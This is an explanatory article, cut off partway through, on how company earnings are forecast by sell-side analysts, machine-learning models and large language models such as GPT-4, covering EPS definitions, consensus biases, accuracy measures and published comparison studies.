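# Forecasting company earnings with reinforcement learning and large language models, and whether this displaces equity analysts

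## Earnings forecasts, the analysts who make them, and how accuracy is measured

An earnings forecast is an estimate of the profit a company will report for a coming quarter or year. Banks and brokers employ equity analysts to make these forecasts. Data companies average the analysts' forecasts for each company, and investors compare the reported profit with that average. Statistical models have also forecast earnings for decades. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do so too, and some developers train them on whether their forecasts came true. Whether models forecast better than analysts depends partly on which profit figure counts as the result and how the error is measured, and neither choice is fully settled.

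### Earnings per share

Earnings per share (EPS) is a company's profit for a period divided by its number of shares. A company that earns $200 million in a quarter and has 100 million shares has an EPS of $2.00.

Public companies in the United States must report EPS under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. GAAP profit includes nearly everything that happened in the period, even things unlikely to happen again, such as a legal settlement, the cost of closing a factory, or a jump in the value of shares the company holds in other businesses. Many companies therefore publish a second, adjusted figure that leaves such items out, known as non-GAAP or "street" earnings. For those companies, analysts mostly forecast the adjusted figure. Butters (2026), in *Alphabet Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level Since 2021*, a note for the data company FactSet, gives the arguments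 for and against it. Supporters think it shows more accurately what a company earns from its day-to-day operations. Critics say that it has no standard definition, so companies can leave out mostly the items that lower their earnings.

Adjusted earnings can be lower than GAAP earnings. For the second quarter of 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA reported adjusted earnings of $2.22 per share and GAAP earnings of $2.46, because the adjusted figure excluded investment gains, while the memory-chip maker Micron reported $25.11 adjusted and $24.67 under GAAP, according to Butters (2026), in *"Mag 7" Companies Reported Earnings Growth Above 100% Boosted by Investment Gains*.

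Data companies choose between the two figures by following whatever basis most of a company's analysts use. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, owns I/B/E/S, the database of analyst forecasts that academic researchers commonly use, and it adjusts reported results to the majority's basis before counting a beat or a miss. This usually works, but in July 2026 it produced an odd result at FactSet, which follows the same convention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported EPS of $9.11 when analysts had expected $2.88. The profit included a net gain of $98 billion, mainly on equity investments and especially on its stake in the rocket company SpaceX, which had gone public in June, according to ABC News' *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom* (2026). Some analysts calculated that Alphabet would have earned $2.85 a share without the gain.

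So Alphabet either beat the forecast by 216 percent or missed it by 1 percent, depending on which EPS is used. Most of its analysts nominally forecast GAAP earnings, the only kind Alphabet has historically reported, and FactSet recorded EPS of $9.11. Amazon similarly reported $5.75 against an expected $1.82, largely because of gains on its investments in the AI company Anthropic. FactSet calculated that excluding these two companies would have lowered the earnings surprise for the S&P 500, the index of 500 large American companies, from 29.2 percent to 10.9 percent. Very little of that difference reflects skill at forecasting advertising or cloud revenue. Anyone who scores a forecasting model on such a quarter has to say which EPS they used.

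### Analysts and the consensus

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish their research for investor clients. Their main product is the research report. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, studied the text of more than 1.1 million reports. A typical report discusses a company's recent results, strategy, competitors and risks, and gives an earnings forecast, a target for the share price and a recommendation on the stock. In one survey that Ke cites, investors choosing the best analysts ranked the written report fifth among their considerations and earnings forecasts twelfth.

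Buy-side analysts work for funds and forecast for the fund's own use, so their forecasts generally stay private. When a study reports that a machine has beaten "the analysts", the comparison is nearly always with sell-side analysts, whose forecasts can be collected in a database.

The consensus is the mean or median of analysts' current forecasts for one company and period. LSEG collects forecasts from over 900 brokers on more than 22,000 companies, and its consensus includes only recent forecasts that use the same accounting basis as the majority. Stockopedia's *About our estimates data* explains that after a profit warning, a merger or a surprising result, once analysts begin to revise their forecasts, LSEG removes those made before the news unless the analyst had already allowed for the event.

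The plain consensus is a decent summary of what analysts think, but it is not the best forecast that can be made from their estimates. LSEG also sells SmartEstimates, which gives more weight to recent forecasts by analysts with good records, and advertises it as more accurate than the consensus. A model that beats the simple average may therefore still be less accurate than SmartEstimates. Many companies have few or no analyst forecasts to compare a model against. According to LSEG's fact sheet *StarMine SmartForecast Model*, more than 28,000 of the roughly 50,000 companies covered by that machine-learning product have little or no sell-side coverage.

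### Why a surprise moves the share price

A share price already reflects investors' expectations. If everyone expects EPS of $2.00 and the company reports $2.00, nobody has a reason to trade on that number. The earnings surprise can move the price. It is the reported EPS minus the consensus, and analysts often express it as a percentage of the consensus.

Share prices have tended to fall more after a miss than they rise after a beat. Late in 2023, FactSet reported that over the previous five years prices had risen an average of 0.9 percent after a beat and fallen an average of 2.3 percent after a miss, measured from two days before the announcement to two days after. By November 2026, the five-year average fall after a miss had grown to 3.1 percent. In the quarter then being reported, the average fall was only 1.1 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are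 just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

Despite these averages, the earnings surprise explains only about 5 percent of the variation in same-day share-price moves, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. The same article describes a live test by the economists Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025, in which the best AI models explained about 17 percent. The models seemed to pick up details of executives' calls with investors, such as their outlook for coming quarters and the language they used to discuss results. A more accurate EPS forecast is therefore useful to a trader, but even a perfect one would leave most of the day's price move unexplained.

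### Two habits that bend the consensus

Quarter after quarter, analysts' forecasts for large American companies are too low. If the consensus were too high as often as too low, about half of companies would beat it, but the long-term average in the I/B/E/S data is 67 percent, according to Dhillon's *S&P 500 Earnings Dashboard 25Q3* (2025). The share has been higher recently. When 88 percent of S&P 500 companies had reported for the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent of those had beaten the consensus, against a five-year average of 78 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

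Companies contribute to this. Many issue guidance, their own public estimates of coming EPS, and executives also talk to analysts in meetings and on the phone. Low expectations are easier to beat. In the *Fortune* article *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates*, Roberts (2026) retells a story from the magazine's 1997 archive. After Microsoft's Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer gave a gloomy presentation, a Goldman Sachs analyst congratulated them on having frightened the audience, and the two men high-fived.

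Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined a pattern in which analysts start out optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat. They found it most pronounced where the company or its insiders sold shares after the earnings announcement, when a positive surprise is most profitable for them.

The walk-down also appears in aggregate forecasts. According to Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, analysts have cut their S&P 500 forecasts during a quarter by an average of 2.2 percent over the past five years and 4.2 percent over the past twenty. FactSet calls guidance negative when it falls below the previous day's consensus. Over five years, an average of only 41 percent of the companies giving quarterly guidance have guided above that consensus.

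The third quarter of 2026 appeared to break the pattern. MarketWatch's *Corporate America has never been this upbeat about future profits* (2026) reported that 72 of the 116 companies that gave guidance guided above the consensus, a record number. Analysts raised their forecasts for the index in July and August instead of cutting them. But rising oil prices had pushed up the energy forecasts, and forecasts still fell in seven of the index's eleven sectors. Of the companies, 84 percent still beat the consensus, though overall earnings were only 2.7 percent above estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5 percent. Guidance above the consensus can still be lower than what the company privately expects to report.

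Analysts themselves distort the figure by herding, which means moving their forecasts towards everyone else's. The head of research at Zacks, a firm that compiles consensus estimates, told Roberts that "there is safety in numbers" and that even analysts with a strong view of the coming quarter typically shift their published forecasts towards the others. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) identifies job security as a reason for herding. It found that inexperienced analysts who made bold forecasts were more likely to lose their jobs than experienced ones who did so, even after allowing for accuracy, and that inexperienced analysts strayed less from the consensus.

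Herding does its damage through the arithmetic of averages. Suppose that each of *n* analysts makes errors of typical size *s* (the standard deviation), centred on zero, and that the errors of any two analysts have correlation *r*. The typical error of their average is then

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With twenty analysts and independent errors (*r* = 0), averaging shrinks the typical error to 22 percent of a single analyst's. With a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks only to 72 percent, and adding more analysts would not bring it below 71 percent. When analysts copy one another, averaging helps less because their forecasts contain less independent information. Herding alone does not push the consensus up or down, but it helps keep the consensus low once guidance has lowered it.

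Still, analysts do not simply repeat one another. Ke compared pairs of analysts and found that their short-term forecasts differed more when their reports cited different facts or expressed different opinions about the future. He also confirmed an older finding that short-term forecasts underreact to news. When analysts raise a forecast, they tend not to raise it enough, so the size of the revision helps to predict the remaining error. The text of their reports also predicts their errors.

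A model can learn to correct predictable errors. Roberts makes the broader claim that machines aren't subject to peer pressure or calls from executives, and he cites Samaya, an AI startup whose forecasts were more accurate than the consensus for 40 of 50 companies. He is only half right, because a model that uses company guidance and analysts' forecasts takes in the same massaged numbers. Its advantage is that it can learn from past quarters how much to add back.

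### Measuring accuracy

Researchers score forecasts in several ways, and four measures come up again and again.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between forecast and reported figure, ignoring its sign. For reported figures *A* and forecasts *F* on *n* companies, it is

(|*A*₁ − *F*₁| + … + |*A*ₙ − *F*ₙ|) / *n*.

Price-scaled error divides the gap between each forecast and the reported figure by the company's share price before averaging, since a ten-cent error matters more for a $5 share than for a $500 one. Direction accuracy is the percentage of forecasts that correctly predict whether earnings will rise or fall, usually compared with the same period a year earlier. Win rate is the percentage of cases in which one forecast comes closer to the reported figure than another.

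An invented example with three companies shows how far the measures can disagree.

| Company | Reported EPS | Consensus | Model | Consensus error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | | | 0.083 | 0.153 |

Either forecaster could truthfully be called more accurate, depending on the measure. The model is closer on companies A and B, so its win rate is two out of three, but one bad miss on company C makes its mean absolute error almost twice that of the consensus. If the shares trade at $20, $40 and $100, the two forecasters tie, each with an average price-scaled error of 0.20 percent, because C's high share price reduces the weight of the model's miss. And if last year's EPS was 1.02, 2.05 and 1.05, the model correctly predicted the direction of the change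 in EPS for two companies and the consensus for none.

The best measure depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who uses them to value companies will care a lot about the 40-cent miss, while someone placing many small, equal bets may care more about how often the model is closer.

Win rate needs particular care because the consensus tends to be too low. A forecaster who knew nothing about any company could add one cent to every consensus forecast and be closer than the consensus whenever a company beat it by more than half a cent. In the third quarter of 2026, this rule would have won for close to 84 percent of the S&P 500 companies that had reported, but it could not have lowered the mean absolute error by more than a cent. For large American companies, a win rate of 60 or 70 percent is therefore no evidence of insight unless it also beats a crude correction like this one.

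Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness: one unusual company can distort it. On the $9.11 basis, the consensus for Alphabet was off by $6.23, which would add more than 12 cents to the average error in a test of fifty companies. A careful study reports both a win rate and an average error, along with its treatment of outliers.

### Language models in brief

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Prompting means giving the trained model a request in words, perhaps with a company's accounts attached, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to a task by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as past financial statements paired with the earnings that followed. Reinforcement learning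 is training that scores the model's own outputs with a reward and makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. If a model with a 2025 cutoff is used to "forecast" a company's 2022 earnings, its training text may already include the result.

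## Machine-learning models against analysts on past data

The simplest earnings forecast, a random walk, assumes that next year's EPS will equal last year's. From the 1970s researchers built more elaborate time-series models, which extrapolate from a company's past earnings, but analysts were more accurate. Nguyen (2020) reviews this work in *Man vs. Machine* and gives one likely reason, which is that analysts can use news as it arrives, while a time-series model gets new data only when the company next reports earnings.

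Bradshaw and co-authors (2012) found that the random walk was more accurate than analysts at longer horizons, for smaller or younger companies, and when analysts predicted a fall or a large change in EPS. So even a simple model can beat analysts on distant earnings. Machine-learning models trained on accounting figures, share prices and economic data should do better than a random walk, and since about 2020 researchers have tested whether they also beat analysts on near-term earnings.

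### How a model trains on a rolling window

Many of these models use decision trees, which sort companies into groups by a series of cut-offs. The forecast for a company is the average EPS of past cases in the same group. In an example from *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023), the first cut-off divides companies by their past EPS. The 57 percent of cases below it get a forecast of $0.06, and the rest get $0.73. The tree then divides the lower group by past EPS again and the upper group by share price, and so on. At each step the algorithm picks the variable and cut-off that most reduce the average squared error.

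A single tree with many splits tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this by averaging many trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of cases and chooses each split from a random subset of the variables, so the trees make different mistakes. Boosting instead builds trees in sequence, training each new tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree forecasts $1.00 and the company earned $1.50, the second tree trains on the missing 50 cents. The model adds only a fraction of each correction. If that fraction is 0.2 and the second tree predicts the 50 cents exactly, the forecast rises to $1.10.

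A back-test with a rolling window runs like this:

1. Choose a forecast date, such as the end of March 2010.
2. Collect cases whose results came out in the window before that date, such as the previous twelve months. Each case pairs a reported EPS with what was public about the company when the forecast would have been made.
3. Train the trees on those cases.
4. Give the trained model the figures that were public at the end of March 2010, and store its forecasts.
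5. Move the window forward by a month or a year, retrain, and forecast again.
6. Compare all the stored forecasts with reported EPS and with analysts' forecasts from the same dates.

The procedure is supposed to prevent look-ahead bias, but future information can still leak in. Statistical agencies revise economic data, so a researcher who downloads today's figures for 2010 gets numbers that nobody had in 2010. Van Binsbergen and colleagues avoid this by using the figures as first published. A subtler leak occurs when researchers choose predictors because later research showed that they worked. To avoid this, *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) uses raw accounting items instead of financial ratios.

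### A forest that includes the analysts' forecasts

Van Binsbergen and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests, on American companies from 1986 to 2019. Every month they trained a random forest of 2,000 trees on the latest year of data, or the latest two years for forecasts two years ahead. The inputs were past EPS, share prices and returns, 67 financial ratios, four economic indicators and the analysts' own forecasts. Each horizon had more than a million company-month observations.

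The forest had a lower mean squared error than the analysts at all five horizons. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and reported EPS, so large misses raise it disproportionately. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, shows what the analysts' error would have been with their average over-optimism subtracted from every forecast.

| Horizon | Analysts' average excess | Analysts' squared error | Forest's squared error | Analysts' squared error minus average excess |
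|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | $0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| 2 quarters | $0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 3 quarters | $0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | $0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.662 |
| 2 years | $0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 1.862 |

The improvements are modest, between 2 and 8 percent. At one and two years, subtracting a single fixed number from every analyst forecast would have done slightly better than the forest. That comparison favors the fixed number, since nobody knew in 1986 how far forecasts would exceed earnings on average. Still, it suggests that much of the forest's advantage at long horizons comes from correcting analysts' average optimism. At the quarterly horizons, the fixed correction closes less than half of the gap between the analysts and the forest, so the forest is doing more than correcting average optimism.

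These analysts were too optimistic, whereas the consensus for large American companies is usually too low by the time they report. Both can be true because the forest's sample includes many small companies and forecasts made long before the results, when analysts have barely begun to lower their estimates. A few large disappointments can also make the average forecast too high even if most companies beat theirs.

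The random forest is better described as a way of correcting analysts' forecasts than as an alternative to them, because those forecasts were its most important input. They accounted for about 20 percent of the total importance of its variables, ahead of past EPS at 15 percent and the share price at 10. Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that analysts have useful information beyond the accounting and economic data.

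The same study reported that a strategy of buying shares where analysts were least optimistic relative to the forest, and betting against those where they were most optimistic, earned 1.54 percent a month after adjustment for five common risk factors. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attributed this profit to look-ahead bias and found that it disappeared when they removed the bias. They also found that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, forecast as accurately as the forest and made better trading profits.

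This serious correction removes the main evidence that the random forest's forecasts contained information not already reflected in market prices. It also weakens the claim that forecasting earnings requires complicated non-linear models. The accuracy figures came from the same research design, so they warrant some caution too. The finding that analysts are too optimistic at long horizons is much more reliable because it depends only on their forecasts and the reported results.

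### Models without the analysts' forecasts

A fairer comparison keeps the analysts' forecasts out of the model. Cao and You (2024), in *Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning*, trained models to forecast earnings from financial statements and found them more accurate than both earlier statistical models and the analysts' consensus. They attribute the greater accuracy to predictors that older models ignored and to non-linear relationships. For example, each extra dollar of investment may add less to profit than the one before. The new information in the forecasts also predicted share returns. After adjustment for risk, the fifth of stocks with the most favourable new information returned about 0.34 to 0.77 percent a month more than the fifth with the least favourable.

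In *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, Chen, Cho and colleagues (2022) predicted only whether next year's earnings would rise or fall, because the amount is harder to predict. Their random forests and boosted trees used far more detail from company accounts than the few ratios used in earlier work. Given one company whose earnings rose and another whose earnings fell, the models rated the first as more likely to have an increase about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models did better than conventional regressions and analysts.

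The University of York's *AI outperforms humans in predicting company profits, study finds* (2026) describes a newer study with a similar figure from a much longer period. Models using only accounting data from more than 21,000 American companies between 1967 and 2022 predicted the direction of earnings with 70 percent accuracy. Neural networks did best, and models trained on all industries together beat models trained on one industry at a time. Recent quarterly trends mattered most for earnings one year ahead, while return on invested capital and financial stability mattered more over five years.

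Despite its headline, the York announcement gives no accuracy figure for analysts, so it doesn't show that they read accounts less accurately than the model. The 70 percent score also needs to be compared with that of a forecaster who always predicts a rise, who would score above 50 percent because earnings usually rise more often than they fall. York does have good evidence that accounts contain information about future profits.

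*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), another well-known study, found only a narrow lead for the machine. Its "AI analyst" combined data on companies, industries and the economy with text from disclosures, news and social media. In a summary for IR Magazine, the researchers report that it was more accurate than 54.5 percent of analysts' target prices, again without using analysts' forecasts as inputs. A target price is a forecast of the share price, which depends on investors' moods and interest rates as well as on earnings, so the study is only indirect evidence about EPS.

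Nguyen found that analysts still forecast earnings more accurately than a machine-learning model. In her undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School, she trained boosted trees on 33,925 observations from 2013 to 2016, using 268 predictors from earlier research, and tested the model on 6,536 observations from 2017 to 2019. The sample included all companies with analyst coverage for which she had accounts, regardless of how many analysts followed them. The analysts' median error was 1.80 percent of EPS, compared with 4.48 percent for the model.

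The thesis also reports a lower mean error for the model than for the analysts, 1.92 percent against 5.31, but the model's mean is incompatible with its median absolute error of 4.48 percent, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If the median is correct, half of the errors are at least 4.48 percent, and the mean must be at least 2.24 percent even if every other forecast was perfect. The model also relied almost entirely on accruals, the gap between profit and cash received, and the limits of one computer's memory determined the choice of years. The thesis is weak evidence in the analysts' favor, though a much larger study had similar results.

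### Soft information

Ye compared analysts and models in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024, using a database of more than 20 million analyst forecasts. Each time an analyst forecast a company's annual EPS, a model trained on that country's previous five years made its own forecast for the same company and date. The models included regressions, tree models and neural networks. They used accounting, market and economic figures, but not text or analyst forecasts. Ye looked only at forecasts made less than a year before the results.

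American analysts came closer than the model in roughly 85 to 90 percent of these pairs. Timing probably explains part of the apparent conflict with Cao and You's result. An analyst who forecasts annual EPS in November has already seen three of the four quarterly results, and has often heard the company's guidance for the fourth. Ye's models had no access to guidance. Ye also wanted to compare countries with one consistent method rather than find the strongest possible model, so a stronger model could have beaten the analysts more often.

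The models are slowly catching up with the analysts. Between 2016 and 2022, the chance that an analyst's forecast was more accurate than the model forecast it was paired with fell by about half a percentage point a year across the countries studied.

Ye attributes the analysts' lead to soft information, such as the tone of a manager's answer or an impression from a factory visit. The European law MiFID II offers a partial test. From 2018 it made fund managers pay for research separately from trading fees, and brokers cut back their research. If analysts win because they gather soft information, the machine should win more often when brokers do less research. Ye found that the machine's win rate rose by 3 percentage points in the affected countries, or 4 in an alternative version of the test. Analysts therefore seem to lose some accuracy when their employers spend less on research.

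In a second test, the machine's win rate fell by 19 points when countries adopted IFRS, a common set of international accounting rules. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about 5 to 33 points. The fall is surprising because IFRS made company accounts easier to compare, which might be expected to help a model built on accounts. Ye suggests that analysts made better use of the improved accounts. Another possible explanation is that, for several years after the change, a five-year training window mixes accounts prepared under the old and new rules, which could make the model temporarily worse.

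An earlier draft, Ye (2025), *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, tries to measure soft information directly, using a method from De Silva and Thesmar (2024). It writes analyst *j*'s forecast for company *i* as

*F*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼ.

Here *x* is the model's forecast from public data, *z* is soft information, *b* is the analyst's bias and *η* is noise (random error). Nobody can observe the last three separately, so the method estimates them from how forecasts and earnings move together.

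First, a model predicts both the reported earnings and the analysts' forecasts from public data. Subtracting the predictions leaves the unexpected part of each, *π*\* for earnings and *F*\* for forecasts. Three relationships then identify the components:

- Cov(*π*\*, *F*\*) = *αΘ*. Unexpected forecasts that match unexpected earnings point to real information.
- Cov(*F*\*ⱼ, *F*\*ₖ) = *α*²*Θ*. Two analysts with the same soft information should depart from the model in the same direction.
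- Var(*F*\*) = *α*²*Θ* + *Σ*. Whatever variation the analysts do not share is noise.

*Θ* is the variance of soft information, *Σ* the variance of noise, and *α* how strongly analysts respond to what they know. Suppose the three left-hand sides are 0.80, 0.64 and 1.00. Dividing the second by the first gives *α* = 0.8, so *Θ* is 1.00 and *Σ* is 0.36. These analysts move their forecasts by only 80 cents for every dollar their soft information justifies.

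If analysts herd, copying each other's mistakes, the second covariance rises even though nobody has learned anything about the company, and the method underestimates both soft information and noise. Ye's definition of soft information includes local news and the written parts of company reports, because the benchmark model cannot use them. But these sources are public, and a model that reads text could use them, so part of the analysts' measured advantage may come from reading rather than from private contacts.

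Ye applied the method to more than 200 economic shocks and found that soft information helped analysts most at short horizons, while bias and noise grew at longer ones. The July 2025 draft gives few numbers. In it, Ye wrote that machines tend to dominate where public information is rich, but the November paper, which compares countries within the same year, finds that rich information favours analysts. Ye's homepage now lists the work on crises and on soft information as separate papers in progress.

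### When each side wins

The forecast horizon makes the clearest difference to how analysts and models compare. In Ye's study, analysts win most comparisons within a year, and in the July draft the models close the gap beyond two years. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tested a neural network that processes a company's past figures in sequence. On quarterly earnings, the network was less precise than analysts, although its typical error was more than 6 percentage points lower than the random walk's. On annual earnings, analysts' forecasts were typically 13.5 percent too high, while the network's typical bias was about 1 percent. The analysts in van Binsbergen and colleagues' sample were also most over-optimistic at the longest horizons. Analysts know more about the current quarter, but cues such as a manager's tone of voice are little help in predicting profits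 two years away.

Machine forecasts compare better with analysts' forecasts for small companies than for large ones. Bradshaw and co-authors found this even for the random walk, and York's neural networks worked best on value stocks and small to medium-sized companies. Analysts in the van Binsbergen sample were also more over-optimistic about smaller companies. This is probably partly because fewer analysts follow small companies, so each mistake has more effect on the consensus. For a company with no analysts, a machine only has to beat a random walk or another simple model. Most tests against analysts cannot show how well it does there, because they need an analyst forecast for comparison.

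It is less settled whether complexity favours analysts or machines. Cao and colleagues found that people had the advantage with complex companies that own many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, while their AI analyst did better where information was transparent but there was a lot of it. In the 2021 version of *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, complexity favoured the machine, and people remained competitive where the work required institutional knowledge, such as knowledge of intangible assets. It seems reasonable to expect analysts to do well with a drug company waiting for trial results, but this research alone doesn't establish that.

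Analysts may forecast better than models early in an economic shock but lose that advantage as it continues. In the first weeks of a pandemic, a model trained on the previous five years has little relevant data, while analysts can call companies and ask which factories have closed. In a July draft, Ye found that analysts beat the models at the start of a crisis. In 2020 they expected a quick recovery, but as the pandemic continued their forecasts became more biased and erratic, and the models overtook them. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts' optimism relative to the random forest rose sharply around the internet bubble and the financial crisis. Both results suggest relying more on a model once several quarters of crisis data are available, although Ye's evidence on timing is preliminary.

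### Combining the two forecasts

Even a less accurate machine can improve an analyst's forecast if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both have errors centred on zero, with typical sizes *a* for the analyst and *m* for the machine, and the errors have correlation *r*. The weight on the analyst that minimises the squared error of their average is

(*m*² − *r* × *a* × *m*) / (*a*² + *m*² − 2 × *r* × *a* × *m*).

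If the analyst typically misses by 10 cents, the machine by 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the best mixture is 72 percent analyst and 28 percent machine. Its typical error is 9.6 cents, lower than either alone. Giving the machine some weight can reduce the error whenever the correlation is below *a*/*m*, the analyst's typical error divided by the machine's, which is 0.83 here. Above that, averaging in the machine makes the analyst's forecast worse.

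Ball and Ghysels tested a combination of analysts' forecasts and an automated model that uses data arriving at different frequencies, such as daily prices and quarterly accounts. According to Nguyen's summary, the combination beat analysts alone, and the model by itself beat analysts for smaller companies and where analysts disagreed more. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' forest also combines analysts' forecasts with a company's other figures, which it uses to learn how much to trust an analyst. Since Zhang and colleagues found linear models equally accurate, a simple weighted formula may capture most of the benefit.

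Cao and colleagues likewise found that people and machines complement each other. Analysts caught up with the study's AI analyst over time, especially where they could use alternative data, such as satellite images or card spending, and where their employers had built up AI capabilities. All of these combinations still need some analysts. If a bank stops covering a company, the model loses that bank's forecasts, and no input mattered more than analysts' forecasts in van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest.

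## Language models against analysts on past data

Unlike the random forests and neural networks in earlier tests, a large language model can forecast earnings without first being trained on thousands of past cases. A researcher can give it a company's accounts, ask whether profits will rise, and get an answer with reasons. Several groups have tried this on past data, and they disagree about whether analysts do better.

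### GPT-4 and the direction of earnings

The best-known result in favour of language models comes from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*. They gave a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024 two years of a company's balance sheets and three years of its income statements, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. To keep GPT-4 from recognising a company and recalling what happened to it, they left out the company's name, its industry and all the written parts of its annual report, replaced the years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1, and gave every set of accounts the same layout.

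A simple prompt asked only for the direction. A longer one told GPT-4 to act as a financial analyst and work through four steps:

1. Describe notable changes in the accounts.
2. Choose some financial ratios and calculate them, writing out each formula first.
3. Explain what the ratios mean economically.
4. Put all this together, predict a rise or a fall, and give the reasons in a paragraph.

GPT-4 also had to predict whether the change would be small, moderate or large, and give its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate results, such as a profit margin, that can then influence its final answer.

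The full sample had 150,678 company-years from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021. For the comparison with analysts, the researchers used 39,533 company-years from 1983 onwards, each with at least three analyst forecasts issued in the month after the annual results.

Analysts publish EPS forecasts, so the researchers converted these into predictions of an increase or decrease. They compared the median forecast for the coming year with the street EPS just reported, counting a higher forecast as an increase and a lower one as a decrease. They then checked the prediction against the change in GAAP EPS.

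Suppose a company has just reported street EPS of $2.00, and three analysts forecast $1.95, $2.05 and $2.20 for next year. The median is $2.05, which counts as predicting an increase. The company then earns $2.05 on the street basis, but the cost of closing a factory cuts its GAAP EPS from $1.90 to $1.40. The median forecast matched street EPS exactly, but it is scored as wrong because the test uses GAAP EPS.

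Kim and colleagues chose this measure because analysts scored slightly worse when judged on street EPS. The two kinds of EPS moved in the same direction in about 90 percent of cases, and excluding the remaining cases gave similar results, so the difference between them doesn't explain GPT-4's lead.

| Forecaster | Correct direction (percent) |
|---|---|
| Repeat last year's direction | 49.1 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.3 |
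| Analysts, first month after results | 52.7 |
| Always predict a rise | about 55.5 |
| Analysts, one to three months after results | 56.0 |
| Analysts, four to six months after results | 56.6 |
| Most accurate fifth of analysts, first month | 56.8 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.4 |

The row for always predicting a rise is based on the share of company-years in which earnings rose, which was 55.5 percent in the full sample and similar in the analyst sample. The study does not use it as a benchmark. This strategy requires no knowledge of any company, yet it would have beaten the analysts' first-month forecasts by almost three points. GPT-4 beat the strategy by about five points, so its eight-point lead over analysts makes its achievement look larger than it is.

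The study's second measure, the F1 score, combines the share of predicted rises that came true with the share of actual rises that the forecaster predicted. GPT-4 scored 63 percent on the full sample, ahead of a neural network trained for the task. The measure is less useful here because always predicting a rise would have scored about 71 percent.

Analysts' forecasts implied a rise in earnings in only about 52 percent of cases, fewer than actually occurred. Yet van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts' one-year forecasts are too high on average. A minority of very large overestimates could explain both findings. Alternatively, reducing forecasts to a rise or a fall may lose much of what analysts know, particularly when they expect only a small change.

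On the full sample, GPT-4 was right 60.3 percent of the time, about as often as a neural network retrained every year on the previous five years of accounts, which was right 60.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 had no training on this task, so its general knowledge of business seems to have helped it about as much as thousands of worked examples helped the network.

Kim and colleagues trained another network on GPT-4's written analysis alone, and it predicted the direction of earnings correctly 59 percent of the time. A network that used both the analysis and the accounts reached 63 percent. The passages about financial ratios contributed most.

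GPT-4 made more mistakes with companies that were small, heavily indebted or loss-making, or that had volatile earnings. Analysts were also less accurate with small companies, but the effect was only about half as large. They coped better with losses and volatility, possibly because they knew why a company was losing money. In a regression that included both predictions, each added information to the other. GPT-4's predictions deserved more weight where analysts disagreed or were likely to be biased. As with the older machine-learning models, the evidence favours combining the two over choosing one.

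The preprint server arXiv lists a later version of the study, from February 2025, as withdrawn. SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, has also marked its policy brief on the research by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev as "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request. It says the brief will likely return when the revision is finished.

In October 2025 the same researchers withdrew a different paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), after one of them tried to reproduce its key results independently and the new analysis did not support them. *Bloated Disclosures* had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents explained share-price reactions better than the originals did. The withdrawal notice concerns only that paper and is not evidence of a mistake in the earnings study. But the earnings study's 60 percent figure has been quoted very widely and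 still needs an independent replication.

### Forecasting the amount from press releases

Kim and colleagues mention an early draft by other researchers in which GPT forecast earnings from press releases less accurately than sell-side analysts. The October 2025 revision covers 7,114 quarterly earnings releases. GPT-4 Turbo picked the three sentences in each release most useful for forecasting. It then went through the company's balance sheets and income statements, calculated three financial measures, and forecast GAAP EPS one year ahead. About half of the releases came out after the model's April 2023 knowledge cutoff.

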